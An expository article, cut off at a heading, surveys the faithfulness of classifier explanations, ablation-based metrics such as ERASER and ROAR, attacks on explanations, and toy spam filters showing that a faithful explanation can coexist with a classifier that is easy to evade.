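# Faithfulness and adversarial robustness of model explanations: why a true explanation of a classifier can still be easy to evade

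## What it means to explain, evade and manipulate a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as messages into spam and ordinary mail, film reviews into positive and negative, or photographs into dogs, cats and buses. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples, and the larger ones do so much arithmetic between input and class that nobody can tell from the code why they made a decision. Explainable machine learning tries to supply the reason. Adversarial machine learning studies people who choose inputs to make a classifier go wrong. Both fields bear on how far someone with a correct explanation of a decision can rely on the classifier, or on the explanation itself, when an adversary is at work.

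### Classifiers and explanations

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a list of pixel values or word counts, and returns a probability for every class. Its decision F(x) is the class with the highest probability. For example, a toy spam filter might give weight to only three words: +2 for "free", +1 for "prize" and −4 for "agenda". The filter adds up the weights of the words present and converts the sum s into a spam probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). The message "free prize" has s = 3, which gives a spam probability of about 95%.

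An explanation is a claim about what produced one such output. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its influence on the output. In the most studied form, the scores add up to the output. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) gives this form as a single equation. For "free prize", the scores are 2 for "free" and 1 for "prize", which add up to the sum s. A neural network has no such short table of weights, so an explainer (the method that produces the explanation) has to estimate the scores. One simple explainer takes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes slightly, and displays it as a heat map over the picture.

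A circuit is an explanation of how the model works internally. It identifies a small set of the network's units, and the connections between them, that supposedly produce the model's decision. For instance, someone might claim that a dozen units that respond to ears and snouts produce the decision "dog", and that the rest of the network hardly affects it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

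Claims of either kind can be false and still look convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for conflating faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, with plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They imagined a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

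Their other example is an imaginary system that lays heat maps over text. The map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who used this system would make better decisions, because a sensible-looking map indicates a correct answer, but the maps have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that neither human ratings nor human performance can measure faithfulness. Conversely, if a sentiment classifier had learned to rely on the director's name, the faithful explanation of its output would strike most readers as silly.

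*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared training methods that steer a classifier's explanations, in a controlled setting where the classifier could rely on a shortcut. Two of the methods improved a fidelity score, but less consistently than they improved plausibility. Another could make the classifier more robust to a shift in the shortcut while lowering the fidelity score.

The phrase "true reasoning process" is too vague to test as it stands. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledged that the field had no standard definition of it. They also thought a yes-or-no standard was unworkable, because an explanation approximates the model and loses information, so some input will always show the difference. They called instead for degrees of faithfulness on a particular task or neighbourhood of inputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that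 faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and that one can assess accuracy only against a definite claim. "The word 'free' mattered" is not yet definite, because it doesn't specify which message the word mattered in, or whether the comparison is to deleting the word or replacing it with another.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what produced the model's output, relative to stated inputs and interventions. An intervention removes or replaces some feature or part. The usual tests measure how the predicted probability changes when the named features are removed (comprehensiveness) or when only those features are kept (ablation sufficiency).

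### Evasion and the allowed changes

Evasion means changing an input, within allowed limits, so that the classifier's decision changes but the true class does not. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the idea to 1988. In 2004, two research groups demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters, which are similar to the toy classifier above. About a decade later, others produced them for neural networks that classify images.

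*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) sets two conditions for the ordinary case. People must not notice the alteration, so that the true class stays the same, and the model's predicted class must change. With images, researchers usually keep the alteration unnoticed by limiting the change in every pixel to some small amount ε. Text can't be limited in the same way, because a word either changes or does not, and NIST notes that the altered text has to respect the meaning of the original.

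Researchers usually make adversarial changes unnoticeable, but real attackers don't have to. A spammer, for example, only needs the altered message to still sell the product. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

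A classifier has evasion robustness when no allowed change to the input results in evasion. This is a property of the classifier, not of any explainer, and it depends heavily on which changes are allowed. A filter that no misspelling can evade may still be evaded by adding one word.

### What an adversary can do to a decision and its explanation

When a classifier gives an explanation with its decision, an adversary can target two outputs. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of attacks on explanations, sorts the attacks by how they affect each output.

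| Attack | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | changed | ignored |
| Prediction-preserving | kept | changed |
| Explanation-preserving | changed | kept |
| Dual | changed | changed |

An adversary who kept both would have achieved nothing, so the list stops there.

In the toy filter, adding the word "agenda" to "free prize" is an attack on the decision. It lowers the sum from 3 to −1 and the spam probability from 95% to about 27%, so the message lands in the inbox. The attribution for the original message gave "agenda" no score because that message did not contain the word.

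Baniecki and Biecek illustrate an attack on the explanation with a photograph of a dog. After an invisible alteration, the classifier still returns "dog", but the heat map changes drastically. This can happen, for example, if part of a network sets the score for "dog" to the larger of two pixel values, a and b. At a = 1.00 and b = 0.99, the score is 1.00 and the gradient gives all the credit to a. Swapping the two values changes each by only 0.01 and leaves the score at 1.00, but all the credit moves to b. Both heat maps correctly describe the local slope of the score.

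Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, consist of many linear pieces joined at creases like this one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises 2019 attacks that exploit this geometry. In these attacks, altering the input changes the output by at most the order of the alteration but changes the attribution map substantially. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) includes a similar theorem. It shows that under the paper's condition of local faithfulness at an input, an explanation cannot also meet its stability requirement there, which is that the attributions settle down as the alterations shrink to nothing. The paper suggests smoothing the classifier, or measuring stability away from the points where explanations jump.

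An attack on an explanation can leave the predicted class unchanged but still lower its probability. *eXIAA* (2025), which presents an attack on explanations of image classifiers, therefore reports both the change in the explanation and the change in confidence in the original class. At equal settings, a vision transformer showed larger changes in explanation and smaller drops in confidence than the other networks tested. Such attacks could do harm even when every decision is correct. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a bank's model that correctly rejects a loan application but gives the wrong reason, which leads the applicant to try to fix the wrong problem.

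The opposite combination, in which the decision changes but the explanation stays similar, goes back to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. They tested two image networks and four explainers, using 1,000 photographs for each network that it classified correctly. The adversary had full access to the classifier and explainer, and tried to produce a chosen wrong class together with a heat map like that of the original picture. The attack produced the wrong class in 96 to 100% of trials. For every explainer, the average overlap between the new and original heat maps exceeded one half, the experimenters' threshold for counting a map as plausible. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports the same combination for time series classifiers.

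Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a gap between classifier and explainer. The heat map describes only some of what the classifier does, so an attacker can change one without changing the other. If they are right, a more faithful explainer should make this harder. Vadillo and colleagues regarded it as an open question whether such a gap also contributes to the problem in models that learn to classify and explain in one training process. Another possible reason is that a heat map shows where the influential pixels are but not how the classifier uses them, so a map centred on the animal's head fits "dog" and "wolf" equally well. An unchanged map may be false of the altered picture, or it may be true of both pictures but too coarse to tell them apart.

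Vadillo and colleagues divide the attacks along nearly the same lines as Noppel and Wressnegger, but they compare the explanation with a different reference. Noppel and Wressnegger count an explanation as changed when it differs from the one for the untouched input. Vadillo and colleagues count it as wrong when it differs from the one a knowledgeable person would give, and they also ask whether a wrong explanation at least supports the wrong class. The first comparison measures stability and the second measures plausibility. Neither measures faithfulness, because an altered picture's heat map can differ from both the original heat map and what a person would expect, yet still accurately show what the classifier relied on.

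These examples all leave the classifier fixed and alter a single input. Adversaries can also change the data set, the model or the explainer, and nine of the ten common attacks that Baniecki and Biecek express in mathematical notation do so.

### Three things that "robust explanation" can refer to

When researchers call an explanation robust, they may mean that the classifier is robust, so that no allowed change to the input evades it. More often they are describing the explainer, and mean that small input changes that don't alter the decision also barely alter the explanation. This property, called explanation stability, depends on both the explainer and the classifier, because the sharp bends that make a heat map change abruptly are in the classifier's function.

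An explanation's claim can also be called robust, in a sense unrelated to altered photographs, if it holds up under tests beyond those that first supported it. Suppose the dozen ear-and-snout units still yield "dog" when an experimenter switches off any other single unit. A critic may then look for a hundred other units whose joint removal changes the decision. If the critic finds no such set, the claim is robust in this sense.

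Researchers do not use separate names for these. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, found the stability of explanations called both "stability" and "robustness", and chose "continuity" to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg list "robustness" among the words that authors had used for something close to faithfulness. Noppel and Wressnegger found different groups using "attributional robustness" for different requirements. One requirement is that the difference between two explanations not exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs, whatever their classes, while the other is that explanations be similar only for nearby inputs that receive the same class.

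A defender who picks the wrong requirement can make matters worse. Requiring explanations to stay steady even where the class changes helps an explanation-preserving adversary. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that requiring the explanation to change sharply whenever the class changes instead favours an adversary who wants to disturb both the prediction and the explanation.

### The question and the main views

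Researchers disagree about whether an explanation that correctly names what produced a decision also implies that the classifier resists evasion, that the explanation is stable, or that its claim will survive tests its author never ran. On one view it implies none of these, because the properties belong to different things and a true explanation of a weak classifier accurately describes its weakness. Others hold that an unstable explanation cannot be faithful, since a model that makes the same decision on similar inputs presumably reaches those decisions in similar ways. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover causally faithful ones. Researchers who work with formal logic look for a set of feature values that fixes the decision regardless of the other features, so a complete explanation already guarantees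 that some changes will not alter the decision. Some researchers who study circuits would believe an explanation of a model's internal components only after it has survived the removals most likely to disprove it.

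## How removing features or parts tests an explanation

The usual way to test whether an explanation is faithful is ablation, which means removing whatever the explanation names and measuring how much the output changes. If the word "free" caused a filter to mark a message as spam, deleting it should lower the message's spam score. If the score stays the same, either the word did not matter or something else in the message was enough to produce the decision.

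### The test step by step

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and an explainer gives every word a score. An experimenter deletes the few highest-scoring words from a review and runs the same classifier on what remains. The result for that review is the drop in the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted, and the experimenter averages this drop over all the reviews in a test set. Deleting words usually lowers the probability somewhat, whichever words they are, so a careful experimenter also runs the test with the words ranked at random.

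DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for this purpose, and later papers adopted them. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text data sets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Write p(x) for the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text x, R for the words that the explanation names, and x∖R for the text without those words. Then:

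comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖R)

ablation sufficiency = p(x) − p(R)

Here p(R) is the probability the classifier assigns to the same class when it is given only the named words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low ablation sufficiency.

The toy spam filter gives "free prize" a spam probability of 95%. Deleting "free" lowers this to 73%, so an explanation that names only "free" has a comprehensiveness of 0.22. Keeping only "free" gives 88%, so the same explanation has an ablation sufficiency of 0.07. An explanation that names only "prize" does worse on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.07 and an ablation sufficiency of 0.22.

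Either score can be negative. The filter assigns "free prize agenda" a 73% probability of being ordinary mail, but it assigns 98% when given only "agenda", the word the explanation names. The ablation sufficiency of "agenda" is therefore 0.73 − 0.98 = −0.25.

The two scores can also differ. Suppose another filter marks a message as spam if it contains "free" or "gratis", and a message contains both. The word "free" is enough for the filter to mark the message as spam, so its ablation sufficiency is perfect. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because deleting "free" leaves "gratis", and the filter still marks the message as spam.

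An explanation that names every word in the text gets the best possible ablation sufficiency and tells the reader nothing, so the experimenter has to fix the number of words. DeYoung and colleagues first set it to the average length of the passages that people had marked in each data set. They also used a score that doesn't depend on a single cut-off, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

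AOPC = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ [p(x) − p(x∖R_k)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, |B|

R_k contains the top-ranked words up to the k-th cut-off, and |B| is the number of cut-offs. The paper used five cut-offs, at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. At k = 0 no words have been deleted, so the term is zero. For "free prize", deleting "free" and then "prize" produces falls of 0, 0.22 and 0.45, which average 0.22. Deleting "prize" first produces falls of 0, 0.07 and 0.45, which average 0.17. Both orders end with an empty message, so the better ranking scores higher only because its first deletion causes a larger fall.

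Image researchers more often plot the curve itself. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. A deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as the experimenter removes pixels, starting with the highest-ranked. A good explanation makes the curve drop steeply, which leaves a small area under it. An insertion curve plots the same probability as the experimenter adds pixels in that order, and a good explanation gives a large area. The area under the deletion curve and AOPC measure nearly the same thing. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area between the deletion curve and a horizontal line at the starting probability, p(x), is p(x) minus the area under the curve.

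### Removing parts of a network

The same test works on a circuit. Every unit in a network passes on a number, its activation, which an experimenter can overwrite while the network is running. To check the claim that a dozen ear-and-snout units produce the decision "dog", the experimenter can overwrite their activations and see whether the probability of "dog" falls, which corresponds to comprehensiveness. Overwriting the activations of all the other units and seeing whether the probability stays high corresponds to ablation sufficiency.

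To remove a unit, the experimenter has to choose a number to replace its activation, because a unit, unlike a word in a sentence, can't simply be left out. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over some data set. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another input, drawn at random.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different results. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, and the later layers have adjusted to a nearly constant 5. Setting the activation to zero may ruin the output even though the unit carries almost no information about the picture. Mean ablation replaces the activation with 5.0, which barely changes the output.

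Mean ablation can insert a value that the unit never takes. If a unit is either off at 0 or on at 10, and half of all pictures turn it on, the mean is 5. No picture produces that value, so the later layers' response to it is unpredictable. Resample ablation always inserts a value that the unit does take, but it can still mix activations from a dog and a bus in a combination that no single picture would produce. Its result also depends on which picture is drawn, so one has to average over many draws.

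### Why intervene at all

Ablation is useful because it gives causal evidence. Suppose most of the spam in a test set contains both the word "free" and a row of exclamation marks, but the filter ignores punctuation. The exclamation marks will correlate strongly with the decision "spam", and an analyst who only looks for patterns may well name them as the reason. Deleting them leaves the filter's decisions unchanged, which shows that they were not the reason.

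Deleting a word is also an unusually clean experiment, because the experimenter can run the same classifier on the same review with and without that word. Nothing else differs, so the deletion must have caused any change in the output. A doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, and so has to compare groups of patients.

In the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of explaining a text classifier. One popular method reads off the network's attention weights, which indicate how heavily it draws on each word at one stage of its calculation. The other, LIME, runs the classifier on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the passages that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where higher means closer agreement), so someone judging the two by eye would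 probably have preferred it. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence in its prediction more. LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking.

Even when an experimenter removes a single word from a review, the size of the effect depends on the method of removal. The experiment establishes what happens when that word disappears from that review in that way. Most objections to ablation concern how far this result generalizes.

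### Inputs unlike anything in training

Classifiers learn from ordinary photographs and can behave erratically on very different inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution. A photograph with half its pixels painted grey is one such input. So when the probability of "dog" falls after an ablation, the missing pixels may have been important, or the grey patches may have disrupted the network's behaviour.

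Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this problem can be. Their image classifier, a ResNet-50, was 76.68% accurate on unaltered test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

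Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed remove and retrain (ROAR). The explainer ranks the pixels of every picture in both the training set and the test set. The experimenter replaces the top 10% with the average colour value, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training set, and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. The experimenter then repeats this at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The best explainer is the one whose rankings make accuracy fall most sharply. The method takes a lot of computation, because they trained five networks for each explainer and level, on each of three photograph collections.

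Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on an artificial data set with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve useless ones at the top. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features without retraining the model, so a completely wrong explanation looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all twelve were gone.

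On real photographs, the basic explainers tested, including the plain gradient, did no better than a random ranking, but two variants that combine many noisy copies of an estimate did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of retraining, which is that the network being tested is no longer the one that was explained. In the earlier example of messages that contain both "free" and "gratis", the original filter might rely only on "free", and an explainer that names "free" would then be right. But once "free" has been removed from every message, the retrained filter can learn to use "gratis" instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the correct explanation scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues hoped to detect such cases by removing more and more features until no substitutes were left.

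Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution map's ROAR score can improve even when the map gains no information about the classifier. They blurred maps without using the classifier or the picture. By the data processing inequality, this can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another simple filter, which makes maps blockier, improved it in 74. The results were much the same on ROAD, a later variant of the test.

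On a collection of bird photographs, a retrained network had an accuracy of 71% after half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither removal was based on what the network relies on. The likely reason for the difference is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so scattered holes leave the picture recognisable, while a solid hole can take out a whole wing or beak.

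Song and colleagues also give a small proof that an attribution map can lose all its information about the model and score better. In their example, each picture has two pixels, and the first determines the class while the second is noise. Some models rely on the first pixel and some on the second, and the map always ranks the pixel the model relies on first. If every map is replaced with one that ranks the first pixel highest, the new map carries no information about which model it describes. Its ROAR score still goes up, because the pixel that determines the class is now always removed. An explainer can therefore score well on ROAR by finding what is informative in the data, even if the model didn't use it.

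In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) disagree with Hooker and colleagues about what is wrong with inputs unlike the training data. They argue that if a trained classifier's predicted probability falls when features are replaced, the replacement clearly caused the fall. A classifier trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would not be the classifier being explained.

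Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in training, the output depends partly on things nobody meant to include, such as the random numbers the network started from. Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To test a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a placeholder, so the input is the placeholder alone, whatever the word was. The classifier never saw the placeholder in training and so can't have learned anything about it from the data, but every importance score depends on how the classifier responds to it.

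To test how much the method of removal matters, Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from texts, using five different methods, and measured accuracy. Each method removed the same words, so any difference had to come from the method. The two best methods were using the placeholder and making the network's attention skip the missing words. With BERT, a language model that researchers commonly adapt into classifiers, replacing words with strings of zeros lowered accuracy on film-review sentences by up to 10.45 points more than the placeholder did. Filling the gaps with likely words and averaging over the possibilities was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method, even though it sounds the most natural.

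Their remedy is to train the classifier on reduced inputs from the start. Every training batch contains each text twice, once whole and once with most of its words randomly removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six data sets, but raised accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also removed almost all of the difference between the removal methods tested.

The remedy also lowered many of the explanation scores. On a set of yes/no questions, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by the same search procedure dropped from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to reach on strange inputs, because a search can more easily find a set of words that pushes the classifier's confidence all the way up or down. If so, many published scores partly reflect how strange the inputs are. The remedy only helps people who can train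 the classifier themselves, so it doesn't help with a filter that is already in use.

### The choice of removal method can pick the winner

If the method of removal changes the score, it may also change which explainer ranks highest. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that this is bound to happen because an ablation test is itself an attribution method. Leave-one-out, an older explainer, computes its scores in exactly this way, by deleting one word and recording the fall in probability. A test that deletes words therefore measures how closely an explainer's scores match those of leave-one-out, which gives leave-one-out an obvious advantage.

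They tested this on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with a BERT classifier that got 86.4% of them right. They compared three explainers. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with other words that BERT considers likely in that position, and averages over them. HEDGE scores a stretch of text by replacing all the other words with padding, a meaningless filler, and measuring how confident the classifier remains in its prediction.

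Ju and colleagues scored all three by the average change in predicted probability. They also call this score AOPC, but unlike the ERASER version, it doesn't average over several cut-offs. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Explainer | Deleting important words | Replacing important words | Padding unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
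| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each explainer scores best when the test resembles its own procedure. Measuring the area under the deletion curve instead did not change which explainers scored best for deletion and replacement.

The evidence is stronger for some of the three methods than for others. Leave-one-out and Marg swap ranks when only the method of removal changes, although Marg's lead under replacement is small. HEDGE came last in every test that altered the words rated important. It came first only when Ju and colleagues changed two things at once, padding the gaps and altering the words rated unimportant.

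Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare explainers at all. A milder conclusion seems to fit the results just as well. Asking which words matter if they disappear is different from asking which words matter if another likely word takes their place, and two explainers can each be right about one of these questions. The table does rule out any ranking of explainers that doesn't specify how the experimenter removed the words.

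Explanations can also be tested without removing anything. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) gave multilingual classifiers the same sentences in English and in translation, and checked whether an explainer gave matching words similar scores. Translations are ordinary text, so this test avoids the problem of strange inputs. LIME, which did very well on ERASER, came close to the bottom, with an average correlation of 0.04 between the scores for matching words. A gradient-based method reached 0.72. The classifiers were different, so this doesn't directly contradict the ERASER results. The test also assumes that a classifier processes similar inputs in similar ways. Ablation doesn't need this assumption, and Ju and colleagues reject it elsewhere in their paper.

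### Explanations built to score well

Anyone who knows the ablation test can search for explanations that score well on it. Hase and colleagues did so openly. One of their methods draws random sets of words, runs the test on each and keeps the set with the best score. With the same compute budget, it beat LIME on ablation sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. Hase and colleagues consider this acceptable, provided that the classifier has been trained on reduced inputs. If the score measures what one wants from an explanation, the explanation with the best score is the one to choose.

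Chowdhury and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar exercise. They built an image explainer called SHAPE, whose output they describe as adversarial explanations that fool the tests. SHAPE applies 6,000 random masks to a picture, each hiding about nine tenths of it, and records how much each mask changes the probability of the class. A pixel's score is the average change over all the masks that hide it.

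On ResNet-50, SHAPE had an insertion area of 0.771 and a deletion area of 0.104. GradCAM, a widely used gradient-based explainer, did worse on both, with 0.684 and 0.223. SHAPE scored about the same as RISE, an established explainer that also uses random masks. Yet the SHAPE maps are mostly scattered blotches that people can't make sense of, and they often highlight areas away from the object. Chowdhury and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the tests and bring back human judgement.

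This doesn't follow, because their complaint is about plausibility. A network may well rely on scattered patches of background, so the experiment doesn't show that the SHAPE maps misdescribe it. The experiment does show that someone can get a high score by designing an explainer around the test, much as Ju and colleagues would predict, and that a high score doesn't mean anyone will understand the explanation.

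### Testing the tests

The dispute over SHAPE is hard to settle because nobody knows the true explanation of the network's decision. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) avoids this problem by creating cases where the true explanation is known. It studies language models that explain their answers in words, so its results apply to heat maps and word scores only by analogy.

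Zaman and Srivastava start from a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and edit the model's knowledge in two ways, usually by adding a new fact to its prompt. In one version Rihanna is a researcher, and in the other she is a lawyer. Both versions answer "no", but for different reasons, so the explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first. A good test of faithfulness should give the faithful explanation the higher score. They call the share of pairs in which it does so the test's diagnosticity, counting a tie as one half. A test that assigned scores at random would get 0.5.

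Most of the tests they examined alter the model's written reasoning and measure how far the probability of its answer falls. Filler Tokens replaces the reasoning with dots, which makes it the test most similar to comprehensiveness. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Adding Mistakes inserts errors, and Paraphrasing rewords it, which should not change the answer if the explanation is faithful. The table gives the diagnosticity of each test for two small language models, Qwen and then Gemma.

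| Test | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Several-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |

Filler Tokens was the only test that beat chance throughout, though by a modest margin on multi-step reasoning with Gemma. Several of the other scores are below 0.5, meaning the test rated the wrong explanation higher more often than the right one. Zaman and Srivastava call the results on a fourth task, analogies, unreliable because the edits to the models' knowledge often failed.

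Small scoring choices made a large difference. Scoring Filler Tokens only by whether the answer changes gives a diagnosticity of 0.500 for Qwen on fact-checking, which is no better than chance. Scoring it by how far the probability falls raises this to 0.828. Strange inputs were again a problem. The original version of the test replaces every character of the explanation with three dots, and replacing the whole explanation with a single group of three dots improved the results on most tasks.

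In an earlier draft, Zaman and Srivastava gave no credit for ties and concluded that all the tests often failed to beat a random baseline. For Gemma on fact-checking, Filler Tokens had a diagnosticity of 0.280 in the draft and 0.893 in the published version. In the published version, they note that results depend heavily on whether a rise in probability counts as a negative score or as a change like any other. Since the results from evaluating these tests can change this much between drafts, it would be rash to read much into a small difference between two explainers.

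### What ordinary ablation leaves out

Even if all of these problems were solved, the experimenter would still be averaging over ordinary inputs, under a removal rule fixed in advance. When the average fall over a set of film reviews is 0.19, deleting the named words may still change nothing in some of them. Such exceptions matter little to someone who wants to know whether an explainer is right most of the time, but an adversary needs only one failure and can search for it. The same applies to circuits in adversarial ablation, where a critic can choose which units outside the circuit to overwrite.

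Suppose the toy filter is tested on spam messages that contain "free", "prize" or both, but never "agenda". An explainer that gives "free" and "prize" their true weights, 2 and 1, will get the best scores that any ranking could get on these messages. It would get the same scores if the filter gave "agenda" no weight, because deleting words from these messages can't reveal the effect of a word they don't contain. But adding "agenda" to evade the filter works only on the original version.

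## The view that the properties are separate: a true explanation of a weak classifier

An explanation of why a filter classified a message as spam can pass every ablation test, even though the spammer can evade the filter by adding a single word. On the view that faithfulness and robustness are separate properties, the test results are correct because the explanation is true. The spammer succeeds because the filter is weak, and describing it accurately does not make it harder to evade.

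On this view, the two properties are separate by definition. Faithfulness relates an explanation to a model, for a given input and a given intervention family (the set of removals or replacements over which the explanation is meant to hold). Evasion robustness relates a model to an adversary, for a given set of allowed changes. Replacing a false explanation with a true one therefore changes none of the classifier's decisions, and every message that evaded it before will still evade it.

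A stronger version of the argument is that a faithful explanation can make evasion easier. If a classifier relies on something an adversary can easily change, a true explanation reveals it, while a false one might lead the adversary to change the wrong words.

### Two filters with the same explanation

A basic spam filter shows how a true explanation can describe a classifier that is easy to evade. The filter adds up word weights: 3 for "winner", 2 for "prize", 1 for "free", −2 for "meeting", −2 for "agenda", −1 for "regards" and 0 for any word it doesn't know. It then subtracts 2 to get a score and flags the message if the score is above 0. The logistic function, also used in the earlier toy filter, turns the score into a spam probability. The message "winner prize free" scores 3 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 4, which gives a probability of 0.982.

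Suppose an explainer identifies "winner" and "prize" as the reason. Deleting them leaves "free", which scores −1 and has a spam probability of 0.269, so the comprehensiveness is 0.982 − 0.269 = 0.713. Keeping only those two words gives a score of 3 and a probability of 0.953, so the ablation sufficiency is 0.982 − 0.953 = 0.029. The explanation is good by both measures.

Now suppose the spammer may misspell words, as long as people can still read them, and add innocent words at the end. Neither change stops the message from being spam. Misspelling "winner" and "prize" turns them into unknown words, which lowers the score to −1. Adding "meeting", "agenda" and "regards" instead lowers the score by 5, also to −1, so either change evades the filter.

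A spell-checking filter has the same weights for "winner", "prize" and "free", but it corrects spelling before adding up the weights and gives the three innocent words a weight of 0.

| Message | Basic filter | Spell-checking filter |
|---|---|---|
| winner prize free | 4 (0.982) | 4 (0.982) |
| free | −1 (0.269) | −1 (0.269) |
| winner prize | 3 (0.953) | 3 (0.953) |
| w1nner pr1ze free | −1 (0.269) | 4 (0.982) |
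| winner prize free meeting agenda regards | −1 (0.269) | 4 (0.982) |

The ablation tests use only the top three rows, where the two filters are identical. An experimenter who tested an explanation of this message would get the same scores for both filters and could not tell which one the spammer can evade.

An explanation that names only "free" is unfaithful to both filters. Deleting that word barely changes either filter's output (comprehensiveness 0.029), and keeping only that word is not enough to get the message flagged (ablation sufficiency 0.713).

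| | Basic filter | Spell-checking filter |
|---|---|---|
| "winner, prize" | faithful, evadable | faithful, not evadable |
| "free" | unfaithful, evadable | unfaithful, not evadable |

All four combinations occur, so neither property implies the other.

The spell-checking filter is "not evadable" only when the spammer is limited to the two kinds of change. A spammer who may also use synonyms can write "champion award free". The filter doesn't recognize "champion" or "award", so the message scores −1 and gets through.

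### When an explanation doubles as instructions

The misspelled message and the message with both words deleted have the same score, −1, because the basic filter gives unknown words a weight of 0. Misspelling the words therefore has the same effect on the score as the experimenter's ablation, but a human reader can still understand the message.

This gives a condition for when a faithful explanation reveals an evasion. The probability that remains after removing the named words is p(x) minus the comprehensiveness. With two classes, the removal changes the decision if

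p(x) − comprehensiveness < 0.5

In the example, 0.982 − 0.713 = 0.269, well below one half. If the adversary is also allowed a change that affects the classifier in the same way as removing the words, the explanation lists the words to disguise. Deleting "winner" and "prize" would still work against the spell-checking filter, but a spammer who wants to announce a prize can't leave those words out. How useful a faithful explanation is to an adversary therefore depends on how much the interventions it covers overlap with the changes the adversary can make.

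The two filters show only that it is logically possible for the properties to be separate. Someone could invent a pair of filters to separate almost any two properties, so it matters whether classifiers people have built and trained show the same pattern.

### Early spam filters

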